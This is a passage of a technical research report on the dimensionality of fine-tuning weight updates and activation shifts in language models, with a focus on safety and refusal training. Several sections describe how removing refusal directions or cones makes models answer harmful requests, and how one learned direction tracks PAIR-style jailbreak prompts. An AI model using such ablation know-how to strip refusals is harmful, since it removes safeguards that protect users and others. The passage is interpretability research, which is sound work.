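Scrambled text gives the most concentrated update on both models, with 21% of the energy in a single direction on SmolLM2. This is odd, because a model can learn little from scrambled text beyond how often each word occurs. Altaf tested whether the update mainly pushes the model towards frequent words. The top directions in the late layers line up with word frequency, but so do those of the instruction and code updates, so the result remains unexplained. The scrambled-text result is a good reason not to treat a low stable rank as a sign of well-targeted learning.

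### Same shape, different directions

Two updates can have identical spectra but point in entirely different directions. Altaf therefore measured the overlap, as defined in the previous section, between the 16 strongest output directions of each pair of updates. Identical subspaces have an overlap of 1.

| Pair of updates | Overlap, Qwen | Overlap, SmolLM2 |
|---|---|---|
| Same kind of data, new seed and sample | 0.26–0.32 | 0.34–0.51 |
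| Instructions, Wikipedia and code against one another | 0.20–0.22 | 0.12–0.13 |
| Random subspaces | 0.04 | 0.02 |

The data affects the directions more than the shape of the spectrum. But even runs on unrelated data overlap about five times more than chance, so some directions recur regardless of the text. The section on preservation covers whether any of these recurring directions are specific to safety.

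The signed cosine between whole updates separates different kinds of data much more sharply. It is at most 0.006 for updates from different kinds of data, compared with 0.19 on Qwen and 0.42 on SmolLM2 for two instruction runs with different seeds.

If each update is the sum of a part that both runs share and an independent part, in the same proportions for both runs, then these cosines equal the shared part's fraction of the energy. On Qwen, a second run would therefore reproduce only about 19% of the energy of the first instruction update. Even that may be an overestimate, because the two runs had 19% of their training examples in common.

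### Preference training with half the labels swapped

The study's cleanest test of alignment data uses DPO. Altaf trained the instruction-tuned Qwen model on 10,000 pairs of answers from UltraFeedback, a preference dataset. The control used the same pairs but switched the preferred and rejected answers in half of them, which left no overall preference to learn.

Training on the real preferences taught the DPO models something, since on about 190 held-out pairs two seeds favoured the preferred answer 65% and 74% of the time, compared with 51% for the control, which was trained with half the preferences swapped. Yet the real-preference and control updates were the same size, and their stable ranks were almost equal, at 0.053 and 0.055. Noise would give 0.436. The other rank measures were also nearly equal between the two updates.

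The subspace overlap fails to separate them too. The first DPO run has an overlap of 0.28 with the second seed and 0.27 with the control. Swapping a pair reverses its training signal, and the overlap ignores sign. The signed cosine does better:

| Pair of updates | Signed cosine | Training pairs in common |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, two seeds | 0.084 | 16% |
| DPO and its half-swapped control | 0.040 | 100% |
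| Second DPO seed and the control | 0.001 | 16% |

The fairest comparison is between the first and last rows, because they have the same proportion of shared pairs. The two real runs share something that the second real run and the control do not, and the preference signal is the obvious candidate. Under the shared-part model, only about 8% of a DPO update's energy would recur in a second run. These results come from one small model, one swapped run and fairly weak preference learning, so a larger run could give a different fraction.

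### Released models

Companies train their instruct models on far more data than these experiments used, so Altaf also measured thirteen pairs of released checkpoints, with up to 8 billion parameters. The threshold count is between 91% and 99% of full rank for every pair. The stable rank is 1.6 to 27 times lower than that of noise.

| Update | Size relative to the weights | Entries exactly zero | Directions above the rounding floor | Stable rank | Noise |
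|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B instruct | 7.8% | 2% | 97% | 0.280 | 0.434 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B instruct | 1.2% | 14% | 78% | 0.051 | 0.432 |
| Qwen3-8B | 8.4% | 2% | 97% | 0.082 | 0.373 |
| OLMo 2 1B, DPO stage | 0.4% | 39% | 13% | 0.012 | 0.336 |
| OLMo 2 1B, RL stage | 0.3% | 52% | 3% | 0.013 | 0.336 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-0.5B | 89% | 0.2% | 100% | 0.194 | 0.434 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 156% | 0.1% | 100% | 0.200 | 0.432 |

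The last two rows are specialist models that Qwen's developers trained heavily, one on code and the other on mathematics. Compared with the update of the instruct model that shares its base, the code model's update is more concentrated and the mathematics model's is less concentrated. The models in each pair differ in the amount of training as well as its content, so these comparisons can't isolate how alignment affects the spectrum, but they also don't suggest that alignment produces a distinctive one.

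*GRRR* (Qi, Tang and Zhu, 2026) reports stable ranks for larger models, up to 14 billion parameters. Across 42 training steps and combinations of steps, the average stable rank of the update ranged from 6.6 to 382. These are counts of directions, not fractions. The paper gives no noise baseline, but one can be calculated from the formula for a random matrix. Averaged over the seven matrices in each layer, noise would have a stable rank of about 1,100 for MiMo-7B and about 1,080 for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. MiMo-7B had the highest update value, 382, which is about a third of its noise value. Qwen2.5-Math-7B had the lowest, 6.6, which is less than 1/160 of its noise value.

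Reinforcement learning and DPO updates mostly had lower stable ranks than supervised fine-tuning updates in that collection, but the ranges overlap. One supervised update had a stable rank of 10.7. The supervised updates were also much larger in size, so the difference could come from the training method, the size of the update, or both.

One of Altaf's pairs turned out to be a mistake. It matched the OLMo 2 1B instruction model with the main version of the released base model, the obvious choice of parent. The cosine between their weights is 0.00, so neither descends from the other. The real parent is a checkpoint on a separate branch of the base model's repository. Stable rank alone would not have revealed the mistake, because it is 0.077 for the difference between the unrelated models and 0.080 for the true update. Without the cosine check, the mismatched pair would have produced a plausible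 result about fine-tuning.

### Rounding

Low-precision numbers can distort an update in two places, during training and in storage.

During training, bf16 rounding erases small steps. Near a weight of 0.02, neighbouring bf16 numbers are about 0.00012 apart. The optimiser in Altaf's runs moves a typical weight by up to about 0.00002 per step, so if the weights are kept in bf16, the result rounds back to 0.02. A thousand such steps in the same direction would double the weight in exact arithmetic but leave it unchanged in bf16.

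In Altaf's first attempt, 77% to 98% of the weights never changed for this reason. Shiromani (2026), in *What a Weight Update Buys*, trained Qwen2.5-0.5B in pure bf16 at three learning rates, and 36% to 99% of the weights did not change. Both avoided the problem by keeping a 32-bit copy of the weights. Later work has traced much of the sparsity of reinforcement learning updates to rounding, so rounding may also explain some of the sparsity that Mukherjee and colleagues observed.

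Rounding from bf16 storage is a problem mainly for small updates. Altaf's rounding floor is the largest singular value that simulated bf16 error produces, and only 3% of the directions in OLMo's RL update have singular values above it. The threshold count puts the same update at 92% of full rank, so most of the directions it counts may be rounding error. The stable rank suggests that the update also contains a few real directions. This is too little evidence to generalize about preference or reinforcement learning, so the controlled DPO runs are more informative than OLMo's released ones.

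### What about refusal training?

Altaf's controlled runs cover general instructions and general preferences, and none trains a model only to refuse. The finding that alignment gives weight updates no special shape has therefore not been tested on refusal alone, the behaviour that matters most for the removal hypothesis.

In *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025) fine-tuned all the weights of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B on harmful requests paired with refusals, and measured the stable rank of the update in each layer. It was between about 40 and 100 for most layers, which they call "quite high".

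Against noise, it is low. The next table uses the shapes of this model's matrices.

| Matrix | Shape | Stable rank of noise |
|---|---|---|
| Key and value | 1,024 × 5,120 | 489 |
| Query and output | 5,120 × 5,120 | 1,280 |
| Feed-forward | 13,824 × 5,120 | 1,979 |

A stable rank of 40 to 100 is 5 to 12 times lower than that of noise for the smallest matrices and 20 to 49 times lower for the largest. The refusal update is therefore concentrated, much like the updates from training on instructions, Wikipedia and code. These figures don't show whether it is *unusually* concentrated. Testing that would require a second fine-tune of the same model on harmless data of similar length.

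"High" makes more sense when compared with the handful of directions Xue and Mirzasoleiman had in mind. They then trained LoRA adapters on the same refusals and found that rank 1 was enough. On a benchmark of 310 harmful requests, the adapters made the model about as safe as full fine-tuning did, and they kept more of its reasoning ability. They conjecture that full fine-tuning damages reasoning because it changes many directions that refusal doesn't need.

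The rank-1 result is good evidence that a small update can teach these models refusal. It is weaker evidence for the conjecture, because full fine-tuning differed from the main LoRA runs in which matrices it changed and how long it ran, as well as in rank. The comparison of LoRA ranks is closer to a fair test. In that comparison, rank 1 did best on competition mathematics and at least nearly as well as the other ranks on science questions.

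### When the rank of the full weights stays the same

In *Timber*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) measured whole weight matrices before and after post-training, rather than the update itself, in seven pairs of Llama and Qwen3 models. The entropy rank was about 85% of its maximum and hardly changed. In one key matrix of Qwen3-14B, it was 935 in both the base and instruct models. They take this as evidence that post-training is superficial, and infer that it mostly preserves the singular directions learned in pretraining.

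That inference is flawed because the entropy rank depends only on the singular values, so an unchanged rank can't show that the directions survived. For example, multiplying a weight matrix by a random rotation scrambles the directions and ruins the model but leaves every singular value the same.

Altaf tested the claim with random updates. For Qwen3-0.6B, post-training changes the entropy rank of the weights by 0.13%. A random update of the same size changes it by 0.50%. Both numbers are tiny, but they belong to very different models, as the scores on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, make clear:

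| Qwen3-0.6B | GSM8K accuracy | Change in entropy rank of W |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 59.5% | – |
| Base + random update, two draws | 4.1%, 4.8% | 0.50% |
| Base + random directions with the real singular values | 5.8% | 0.48% |
| Instruct model (base + real update) | 64.5% | 0.13% |

The base and instruct models answered in different formats, so the gap between their scores doesn't measure what post-training added. The collapse under random updates is far too large for formatting to explain. Many of the damaged models' answers ran past the length limit, but even among those that finished, only 7% to 8% were correct, compared with 63% for the undamaged base model.

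The third row matters most. The real update turns the base model into a working assistant, while the update in this row destroys the model's arithmetic. The two have exactly the same singular values, so they score the same on every rank measure in this report and on any other measure that uses only singular values.

Across seven pairs of models, real post-training updates changed the entropy rank of the weights 1.6 to 3.8 times less than random updates did, so post-training does leave a trace in this measure. The trace is noticeable only in comparison with random updates, and it doesn't settle whether post-training is superficial. The damage test covers one small model and one task.

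Similarity between the base and post-trained weights is weak evidence for the same reason. *Block-Level Weight-Space Structure Persists Under Post-Training* (2026) reports that post-training changes nearly every tensor (all 291 in Llama-3.1-8B), yet the cosine between corresponding blocks of the base and instruct models stays above 0.99. A random update would be nearly at right angles to the weights, so it would also keep the cosine above 0.99 if its size were below 14% of theirs. The random update that wrecked Qwen3-0.6B was under that limit, at about 13% of the size of the weights.

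### Singular values that barely move

Qi and colleagues listed the singular values of each weight matrix in order and computed the cosine between the lists from before and after training. The cosine averaged above 0.9999 for every training step they studied. They conclude that post-training reorganises the singular directions and leaves the singular values unchanged.

For most of these steps the size of the update guarantees something close to that. Mirsky's inequality, a companion to Weyl's, limits the total change in the singular values:

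$$\sum_i \big(\sigma_i(W+\Delta W)-\sigma_i(W)\big)^2 \le \|\Delta W\|_F^2$$

The right side is the energy of the update. If the update is a fraction ε of the size of W, the cosine can't fall below √(1 − ε²). In the twelve cases where reinforcement learning or DPO followed supervised fine-tuning, ε was at most 0.007, so any update of that size would give a cosine of at least 0.99997. The largest supervised update had an ε of 0.29, which only guarantees a cosine of at least 0.957, but the measured cosine was 0.99993. It's hard to know how surprising that is without a random update for comparison.

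Their more important experiment splits each update into three parts, based on the pretrained matrix's singular directions, and tests what these parts do. "Reshaping" changes the existing singular values. "Rotation" connects existing input directions to different output directions. "Routing" uses directions outside the pretrained ones, which is possible only in rectangular matrices.

Training had improved the average score on five mathematics benchmarks in 25 cases. Removing the reshaping part lowered that average by at most 4.3 points in 24 of them. The exception was a 1.5-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek trained on the output of its much larger R1 model. It lost 20.3 points and repeatedly got stuck in loops of second-guessing, writing "Wait" about 172 times per answer instead of 46.

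Comparing the updates with noise changes the interpretation of this result. A random update to a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix would put about 0.02% of its energy into reshaping, which has only one number per singular value. Real updates put at most 1.1% there in all but two cases. Removing so little energy rarely hurts, and Qi and colleagues found that removing an equal amount at random was usually just as harmless. Only the two exceptions had enough energy in reshaping for a real test, and their results conflicted. A Qwen3-8B model lost 4.3 points when the reshaping part was removed, compared with 15.2 for a random removal, while the DeepSeek model depended on the reshaping part.

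The split between rotation and routing is also close to what a random update would produce. In OLMo 2 7B, a random update would have 26.9% of its energy in the routing part because of the shapes of the matrices, and the measured figure for supervised fine-tuning was 26.5%. The matrices' rectangular shape therefore mostly explains why post-training puts a substantial share of its energy outside the pretrained directions. The experiments that add each part back separately are better evidence of what the parts do.

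### The Timber edit

Wu and colleagues also used the entropy rank to edit models. Their method, Timber, computes the entropy rank of the update, keeps that many of its strongest directions, and multiplies the remaining singular values by a factor λ below 1. They argue that moving the model partway back to its base state restores some variety in its answers, and they report higher average scores for all seven models.

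The entropy rank of an update is close to its noise value, so the cutoff is very high. For Qwen3-0.6B, the cutoff keeps 83% of the directions and 98.9% of the energy. This model's biggest reported gain was on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 hard science questions with four options each, where accuracy rose from 23.74% to 28.79%. Guessing would score 25%. The gain makes up four fifths of the model's total improvement over five benchmarks.

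The best setting for this model was λ = 0.8, which reduces the weak singular values by a fifth. The edited weights then differ from the unedited ones by about 0.04% of the update's energy. A five-point gain from so small a change would be surprising.

Altaf could not reproduce the gain. At all three values of λ that Wu and colleagues tried, GPQA accuracy changed by less than a point, with confidence intervals of about ±3 points. On GSM8K, the recommended λ of 0.2 left accuracy at 62.3%. Multiplying the whole update by about 0.75 instead raised GSM8K accuracy by 3.4 points, without requiring a choice of rank. On GPQA the same scaling appeared to lower accuracy by about three points, so it isn't a general improvement either.

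Wu and colleagues' own comparison for Qwen3-8B supports the same conclusion. They tried eight simple truncations of the update, and the average scores ranged from 73.84 to 74.58, compared with 74.09 for the unedited model and 74.84 for Timber. Much of Timber's gain is within the spread that arbitrary cutoffs produce.

Altaf's null result comes from one model with its step-by-step thinking mode switched off, and the replication used different prompts and shorter answers than the original evaluation. It can't rule out a gain of one to three points on GPQA. Wu and colleagues also report gains in thinking mode, which Altaf didn't test.

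### How much a unit of weight change does

If neither an update's size nor its spectrum reveals its effect, the alternative is to measure the effect. Shiromani moves a model's weights a very small distance along an update and computes how much its next-token probabilities shift, using the KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. Dividing this by the shift from a random change of the same size gives the update's **leverage**:

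$$\rho = \frac{\text{shift in the outputs along } \Delta W}{\text{shift in the outputs along a random direction}}$$

A leverage of 1 means that the update does no more per unit of weight change than noise would. Here are the values for released models with 7 or 8 billion parameters:

| Training stage | Distance moved, relative to the weights | Leverage |
|---|---|---|
| Late stretches of pretraining | 37–38% | 0.8–0.95 |
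| Supervised fine-tuning | 15–16% | 5.4–5.7 |
| Reinforcement learning from the base model | 0.06–0.15% | 388–1,508 |
| DPO | 0.01–0.1% | 378–22,570 |

The shift in outputs grows with the square of the distance the weights move. A reinforcement learning update that moves the weights by 0.1%, with a leverage of 700, therefore changes the outputs about as much as a random weight change of 2.6%. The update's small size doesn't make it superficial.

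Much of the difference between training methods in the table comes from how far each model moved from its starting point, so the table doesn't reliably rank the methods themselves. In Shiromani's own supervised and DPO runs with standard losses, leverage falls as that distance grows. At equal distances of about 0.1% on Qwen2.5-0.5B, DPO has only two to four times the leverage of supervised fine-tuning. Leverage also depends on the details of the recipe. Repeating the published DPO recipe for OLMo 2 1B reproduced the released model's leverage to within 4%, while a plain DPO recipe from the same checkpoint gave five to six times less. Most of that gap came from combining a loss that corrects for answer length with a batch size of 128.

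Leverage depends heavily on the relationships between an update's entries. When Shiromani kept the size of every entry but randomised the signs, the leverage of post-training updates dropped from as much as 22,570 to about 4 or less. Altaf's random update kept the singular values but not the directions, and it did just as badly at reproducing the real update's effects.

The test texts were web pages, chats, mathematics and code. An update could have high leverage on these because it changes the tone of every answer, while one that changes only responses to harmful requests might show very little. Measuring leverage on harmful prompts, for a refusal fine-tune and a matched control, would better address the question people hope to answer with rank.

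## How many dimensions does the activation shift have?

The spectrum of a weight update is weak evidence of how a model treats harmful requests. The activation shift matrix M is more closely related to that behaviour, because its columns come from prompts that the researcher picks. But its measured dimension depends heavily on how the researcher builds it. For one pair of Llama models, Nakamura reports 95% energy ranks of about 12, 41, 46 and 78, depending on which activations are subtracted from which.

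### The chat-template confound

Nakamura compared the base and instruct versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen-2.5-7B. The 200 harmful requests cover subjects such as cybercrime, weapons, fraud and harassment. The controls are 200 harmless factual questions. The ranks below are averages over layers unless a layer is named.

Instruct models expect a chat template, a set of markers around the request that show where the user's turn begins and ends. Base models come without one. The obvious comparison therefore gives the instruct model the request inside its template and gives the base model the plain text:

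$$M_{\text{naive}} = h_{\text{aligned}}(\text{chat}) - h_{\text{base}}(\text{raw})$$

Adding and subtracting the base model's activations on the templated request splits this into two parts:

$$M_{\text{naive}} = \underbrace{h_{\text{aligned}}(\text{chat}) - h_{\text{base}}(\text{chat})}_{\text{change of model}} + \underbrace{h_{\text{base}}(\text{chat}) - h_{\text{base}}(\text{raw})}_{\text{change of format}}$$

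The change of format doesn't involve the aligned model, so it isn't an effect of alignment. It is probably large at the last token, because plain requests end in many different words while templated requests normally end in the same marker. The naive subtraction therefore compares activations at different kinds of token.

Nakamura gives the base model the same template, so that only the model differs in the comparison. The protocol has four versions of M. The table shows the published ratios converted into numbers of directions.

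| Version of M | What it subtracts | Llama | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | Base without template from aligned with template | 46 | 34 | 34 |
| Template-matched | Base with template from aligned with template | 12 | 17 | 16 |
| Within-aligned | Aligned without template from aligned with template | 54 | 60 | 40 |
| Difference-in-differences | Average template-matched shift on the harmless prompts from the template-matched shift on each harmful one | 41 | 43 | 59 |

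Matching the template cuts the rank by a factor of 3.9 for Llama, 2.0 for Gemma and 2.2 for Qwen. The model doesn't change in the within-aligned row, yet the ranks there are 40 to 60, so formatting alone can produce a shift with many dimensions.

Formatting affects other comparisons of base and instruct models too. *Pairwise Reference Alignment as a Model-Level Ordinal Observable* (2026) scores Qwen2.5 models on how well their preferences match a reference ordering. Using the chat template instead of plain prompts made the average margin much larger for the 3B and 7B instruct models. The instruct models scored higher than their base models at every size, with or without the template.

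Template matching only partly fixes the problem, because instruction tuning taught the aligned model what these markers mean, while the base model was not trained to use them. That difference remains in the template-matched M, and it would be there whether a request was about cake recipes or weapons. Running both models on plain text would avoid it, but would test the aligned model in a format that people rarely use. Nakamura recorded the activations needed for this comparison but did not include it among the four versions.

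### Finding the refusal direction

Matching the template lowers the rank but hardly changes the strongest output direction. Nakamura measured the absolute cosine between this direction and the refusal direction for each version of M.

| Version of M | Llama | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 0.32 | 0.37 | 0.18 |
| Template-matched | 0.34 | 0.39 | 0.18 |
| Difference-in-differences | 0.77 | 0.86 | 0.50 |

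A two-dimensional example shows why it helps to subtract the shift on harmless prompts. Suppose alignment shifts the activations of every harmless prompt by (10, 0) and those of every harmful prompt by (10, 3). Only the second component is specific to harmful prompts, so the direction we want is (0, 1). But the strongest direction of M on harmful prompts is (10, 3), which has a cosine of only 0.29 with (0, 1). Subtracting the harmless shift leaves (0, 3), which raises the cosine to 1.

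This result is partly built into the arithmetic. Write a for the aligned model's average activations and b for the base model's, with the same template on both. The average column of the difference-in-differences matrix is

$$(a_{\text{harmful}} - a_{\text{harmless}}) - (b_{\text{harmful}} - b_{\text{harmless}})$$

The first bracket is the refusal direction before scaling to unit length. If the base model's activations did not distinguish harmful from harmless prompts, the average column would therefore match the refusal direction perfectly, whatever alignment had done. So a cosine of 0.86 is a useful check that the subtraction works, but it isn't independent evidence that alignment shifts activations along the refusal direction.

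The cosine can fall below 1 because the base model makes such a distinction, or because the matrix's strongest direction differs from its average column. There is reason to expect the first, since earlier work cited in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* found that base models already refuse often and that refusal directions from instruct models also work on them. Qwen's 0.50 is an average over layers, and the best layer reaches 0.80.

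### What happens when the mean is removed

Centring a matrix means subtracting its average column from every column, which removes whatever shift all the prompts share. When Nakamura centred the template-matched matrices, the energy rank rose from 12, 17 and 16 to about 78, 76 and 80.

Centring removes the shared shift, which can raise the energy rank. Suppose the shared shift holds 94% of the energy and another 100 directions hold 0.06% each. Reaching 95% takes the shared direction and 17 of the others, so the energy rank is 18. After centring, the 100 weak directions hold all the remaining energy, and reaching 95% of it takes 95 of them. If the shared shift had held 90% and the same 100 directions had split the rest equally, the uncentred rank would have been 51.

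Subtracting a fixed vector from every column doesn't change how the columns differ from one another. The template-matched, difference-in-differences and centred matrices therefore contain the same variation between prompts and differ only in their constant part. Llama's rank rises from 12 to 41 to 78 across the three because the constant shift is large in the first, smaller in the second and absent from the third.

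A constant shift holding about 94.6% of the energy would give a "corrected" rank of 12 even if everything else were structureless noise, so the rank is not a count of twelve things that alignment changed.

When Nakamura lowered the energy threshold from 95% to 80%, the average rank over the middle layers fell to 1 for Llama and Gemma and to about 1.2 for Qwen. In those layers of Llama and Gemma, one direction holds at least 80% of the energy, and Nakamura identifies it as the mean, which is the constant shift.

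Nakamura reports centred ranks only for the template-matched matrix, so it's unclear how much of the 2.0- to 3.9-fold drop comes from variation that the format change added and how much from a change in the size of the constant shift. The cleanest test of the confound would compare the naive and template-matched matrices after centring both.

Averaging over layers also obscures large differences in rank. Qwen's average is 16, but its rank is 5 at layer 13, 19 at layer 18 and 49 at layer 24.

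### Ordinary concepts are low-rank too

Nakamura also computed template-matched ranks for concepts unrelated to safety, on Llama and Gemma only. English against French gave about 32 or 33 directions on Llama and 31 to 37 on Gemma. Questions against statements gave about 35 on Llama and 32 on Gemma. The harmful requests gave 12 and 17, lower by factors of 2.7 and 1.9. All of these ranks are small compared with the 4,096 or 3,584 dimensions available.

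On the harmless control prompts, the shift has a rank of about 24 for Llama, 34 for Gemma and 18 for Qwen. So in two of the families the shift is about twice as concentrated for harmful requests as for harmless ones, and in the third it is hardly more concentrated.

Even the twofold gap could come from how similar the harmful prompts are. Benchmark-style harmful requests resemble one another, and similar prompts should produce similar activation shifts, which increases the share of energy in the mean and lowers the rank. Measuring the shift on 200 closely related harmless requests would test this.

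None of these comparisons has a matched control. The instruct models differ from their base models in everything post-training taught them, including how to hold a conversation. Subtracting the harmless prompts removes the average effect of these differences, but not the effects that vary from prompt to prompt.

### Is the rank above what noise would give?

In a 4,096-by-200 matrix of isotropic noise, which has the same variance in every direction, reaching 95% of the energy takes about 185 of the 200 directions. The centred ranks of 76 to 80 are far below that, so the variation between prompts isn't isotropic noise.

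This is weak evidence of 78 real directions, though, because an energy rank counts the directions needed to reach a set share of the total energy, whether they hold signal or noise. Activations also normally vary much more along some directions than others, and noise with that property would have a rank well below 185 too. A fairer baseline would keep the uneven variances, for example by flipping signs at random as described earlier.

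Nakamura did test whether the rank depends on the number of prompts, at one middle layer of each of two models.

| Prompts | Llama, layer 16 | Gemma, layer 21 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 9 | 12 |
| 100 | 16 | 22 |
| 200 | 17 | 24 |

The rank levels off as prompts are added, and Nakamura takes this as a sign that it reflects signal and not sample size. If M were a constant shift plus isotropic noise, in the proportions that give a rank of 12 at 200 prompts, the rank at 100 prompts would be about 7. The measured ranks barely grew between 100 and 200 prompts, so there is probably some real structure beyond the mean.

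However, the sweep covers only the uncentred matrix, where the constant shift supplies most of the energy. The centred rank could still be growing at 200 prompts, in which case the figure of 78 would partly reflect the sample size. Repeating the sweep on the centred matrix would settle this without new activations.

Nakamura also ran a bootstrap, which recalculates the rank 200 times for each layer, each time using 200 prompts drawn at random from the original 200, with repeats allowed. The resulting ranks have a standard deviation of about 1. But each draw contains only about 126 different prompts, and repeated prompts add no new directions, so the bootstrap ranks are too low. At Qwen's layer 24, the full-sample rank is 49, but the bootstrap ranks average 36, with a 95% range of 34 to 38. The full-sample rank is above the bootstrap range in eight of the nine layers that Nakamura lists, so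 these ranges can't serve as confidence intervals.

There is better evidence that the measure itself works. Nakamura trained a three-layer network with 128 hidden units to follow a safety rule in one corner of its input space, using some methods that should change the activations along few directions and others that should change them along many. A rank-one change gave an energy rank of 1, ordinary fine-tuning gave about 22, and fine-tuning with an added term that pushes the rank up gave 42 to 52. The network has no chat template, so this tests the energy rank but not the template correction.

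### The sampling error of a mean direction

Many studies report a direction instead of a rank, usually an average shift or a difference between two averages. A low cosine similarity between two studies' directions could result from sampling error or from different mechanisms.

Suppose each prompt's shift is a fixed vector plus independent noise with variance σ² in each of d coordinates. Averaging over n prompts leaves an error with a squared length of about dσ²/n. In many dimensions this error is nearly at right angles to the true mean. Let θ be the squared length of the true mean divided by σ², and γ = d/n as before. Then

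$$\cos^2(\text{estimated mean, true mean}) \approx \frac{\theta}{\theta + \gamma}$$

With 4,096 dimensions and 200 prompts, γ is 20.48. For θ = 10, the squared cosine is 10/30.48 = 0.33 and the cosine is 0.57. If two studies measured exactly the same shift, each with its own 200 prompts, the cosine between their estimated directions would be about 0.33.

This is slightly better than the 0.51 that a singular value decomposition achieves for a spike of the same strength, because the decomposition must also estimate how strongly each prompt carries the signal, whereas averaging treats every prompt as carrying it equally. For the same reason, averaging has no detection threshold, and its accuracy declines gradually as θ falls.

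| θ | Share of the energy in the mean | Cosine with the true mean | Cosine between two studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.24% | 0.57 | 0.33 |
| 100 | 2.4% | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| 1,000 | 20% | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| 16,384 | 80% | 0.999 | 0.999 |

The formula assumes isotropic noise and independent prompts. If the noise is stronger along some directions, the average squared error still equals the total variance divided by n, but most of the error is along those directions, and the cosine varies more from sample to sample.

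Sampling error is negligible in the middle layers Nakamura measured, where the mean shift accounts for at least 80% of the energy for Llama and Gemma, so it can't explain why the template-matched direction has a cosine below 0.4 with the refusal direction. Sampling error would matter if the mean shift accounted for a few per cent of the energy or less.

A difference between two averages has error from both, so it needs more prompts than a single average does for the same accuracy. Refusal directions seem strong enough that this doesn't matter much. For Gemma-2-9B, *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* computed a reference direction from 11,872 harmful prompts that the model refused and 8,048 harmless ones that it answered. Directions from random samples of 32 prompts of each kind had an average cosine of 0.96 with the reference, and never less than 0.90. If the errors are independent,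 the directions from two such samples should have a cosine of about 0.96², or 0.92, with each other, and a split-half test also found this value.

The cosines between different categories of refusal are typically 0.4 to 0.6 in that study. Dividing by 0.92 to correct for sampling error raises them only to about 0.43 to 0.65, so most of the difference between categories is real.

The source of the prompts matters more than their number. A direction computed from XSTest, a benchmark of safe and unsafe prompts that look alike, had an average cosine of only 0.70 with directions from the large pool, even though it used 161 refused and 194 answered prompts. Two papers may therefore report different refusal directions for the same model because one used harmless prompts that look more like harmful ones.

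### One dominant direction and several smaller ones

In *The Hidden Dimensions of LLM Alignment*, Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025) also studied how safety training shifts activations, but they counted dimensions differently. They took the already aligned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and trained it further to resist jailbreaks, which are prompts that disguise a harmful request to get past a model's refusals. They trained one version to label prompts as safe or unsafe and another, using DPO, to prefer refusals. In the main experiment, the average harmfulness score of the model's answers to jailbreaks fell from 0.65 to 0.05.

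Let x be a prompt's activations before this training and T(x) the activations afterwards. Pan and colleagues find the matrix W and vector b that best satisfy

$$T(x) \approx Wx + b$$

and call the result the safety residual space. If training changed nothing, W would be the identity matrix I, so they take the singular value decomposition of W − I and count directions by energy rank.

The vector b absorbs any shift that all the prompts share. If training moved every prompt's activations by the same amount in the same direction, M would have rank one, but W would equal I, so W − I would have rank zero. Pan and colleagues' count therefore leaves out the constant shift that dominates Nakamura's uncentred matrix, which makes it more like a count based on the centred matrix.

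The analysis also covers the input directions of W − I, which show what in the old activations triggers a shift, while the output directions of M show where the shift goes. A direction that few real prompts use adds little energy to M, but the singular values of W − I don't depend on how often prompts use a direction.

For the model that learned to label prompts, the energy rank was 1 in the first ten layers, peaked around layer 20 and returned to 1 at the last layer. For the DPO model, it kept rising through the last layer. Pan and colleagues suggest that preference pairs lead to more varied outputs. The labelling task has only two possible answers, which might be enough to explain the drop at the last layer.

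In later layers, the dominant direction predicts refusal about as well as a standard refusal direction. Several smaller directions respond to features of particular jailbreaks. At layer 14, one responds to words such as "imagine", "fictional" and "hypothetical", and another to mentions of ChatGPT, which are common in role-playing attacks.

A third direction responds to "Sure, I'm happy to help" combined with "Imagine", a pattern typical of PAIR, an automated attack that repeatedly rewrites a request until the model complies. When Pan and colleagues removed this direction during generation, the model could no longer refuse PAIR prompts but still refused other attacks. This specific effect is stronger evidence for a separate dimension than any position in a spectrum would be.

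The exact ranks are less certain. The training set had 2,600 prompts, half harmful and half harmless, and each row of W has 4,096 unknown entries. If each prompt supplies one activation vector, infinitely many choices of W fit the data perfectly, and they can have very different singular values. The low ranks would then depend partly on which W the fitting procedure picks. Fitting W on half the prompts and predicting the shift on the other half would show how well it generalizes.

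The starting point also limits the comparison with Nakamura. Pan and colleagues measured what jailbreak training adds to a model that could already refuse plain harmful requests. As they point out, features the model already had would need no update, so they wouldn't appear in the measured shift.

### Refusal cones

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, did not compare models before and after training at all. They searched the activation space of finished chat models for directions that control refusal, using gradient descent on a candidate direction with three goals:

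- Removing the direction should make the model answer harmful requests.
- Adding it should make the model refuse harmless ones.
- Removing it should leave answers to harmless requests unchanged.

Wollschläger and colleagues then looked for cone-shaped regions of refusal directions. A cone of dimension N starts from N directions at right angles to one another and includes every mixture of them with weights of zero or more. The weights can't be negative because the opposite of a refusal direction would work against refusal. The search adjusts the N directions until their mixtures also work as refusal directions. The researchers tested 256 random mixtures from each cone.

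Researchers found cones with up to five dimensions in models from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families. Performance dropped as the number of dimensions grew, especially for the worst mixtures of directions in a cone. Larger Qwen models supported cones with more dimensions. For Gemma 2 2B, the gains from trying several directions levelled off at four dimensions.

Every direction in a five-dimensional refusal cone works by itself. The dimension is therefore a count of alternatives, not of the directions refusal needs, and the functional rank could still be one.

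Perpendicular directions aren't necessarily independent either. Five of them can each have a cosine of 0.45 with a single common direction, so they might all affect the model through that one direction. In a related result, Wollschläger and colleagues found that removing one refusal direction changed how strongly a perpendicular one appeared in later layers.

They therefore searched for directions that don't affect one another in this way, and found several that still controlled refusal, though each new one was less effective. In Gemma 2 2B, removing four or more of them together worked better than removing the usual difference-in-means direction. This is good evidence that refusal has more than one mechanism. The true number could be higher than the search found, because the search can miss directions and it optimised all of them towards the same target answers, which may have made them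 more alike than necessary.

### Can these counts be reconciled?

The published counts range from 1 to about 80, but they measure different things.

| Study | What the number counts | Shared shift | Count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nakamura, template-matched | Directions holding 95% of the shift from base to instruct | Included | 12–17 |
| Nakamura, centred | The same, for differences between prompts | Removed | 76–80 |
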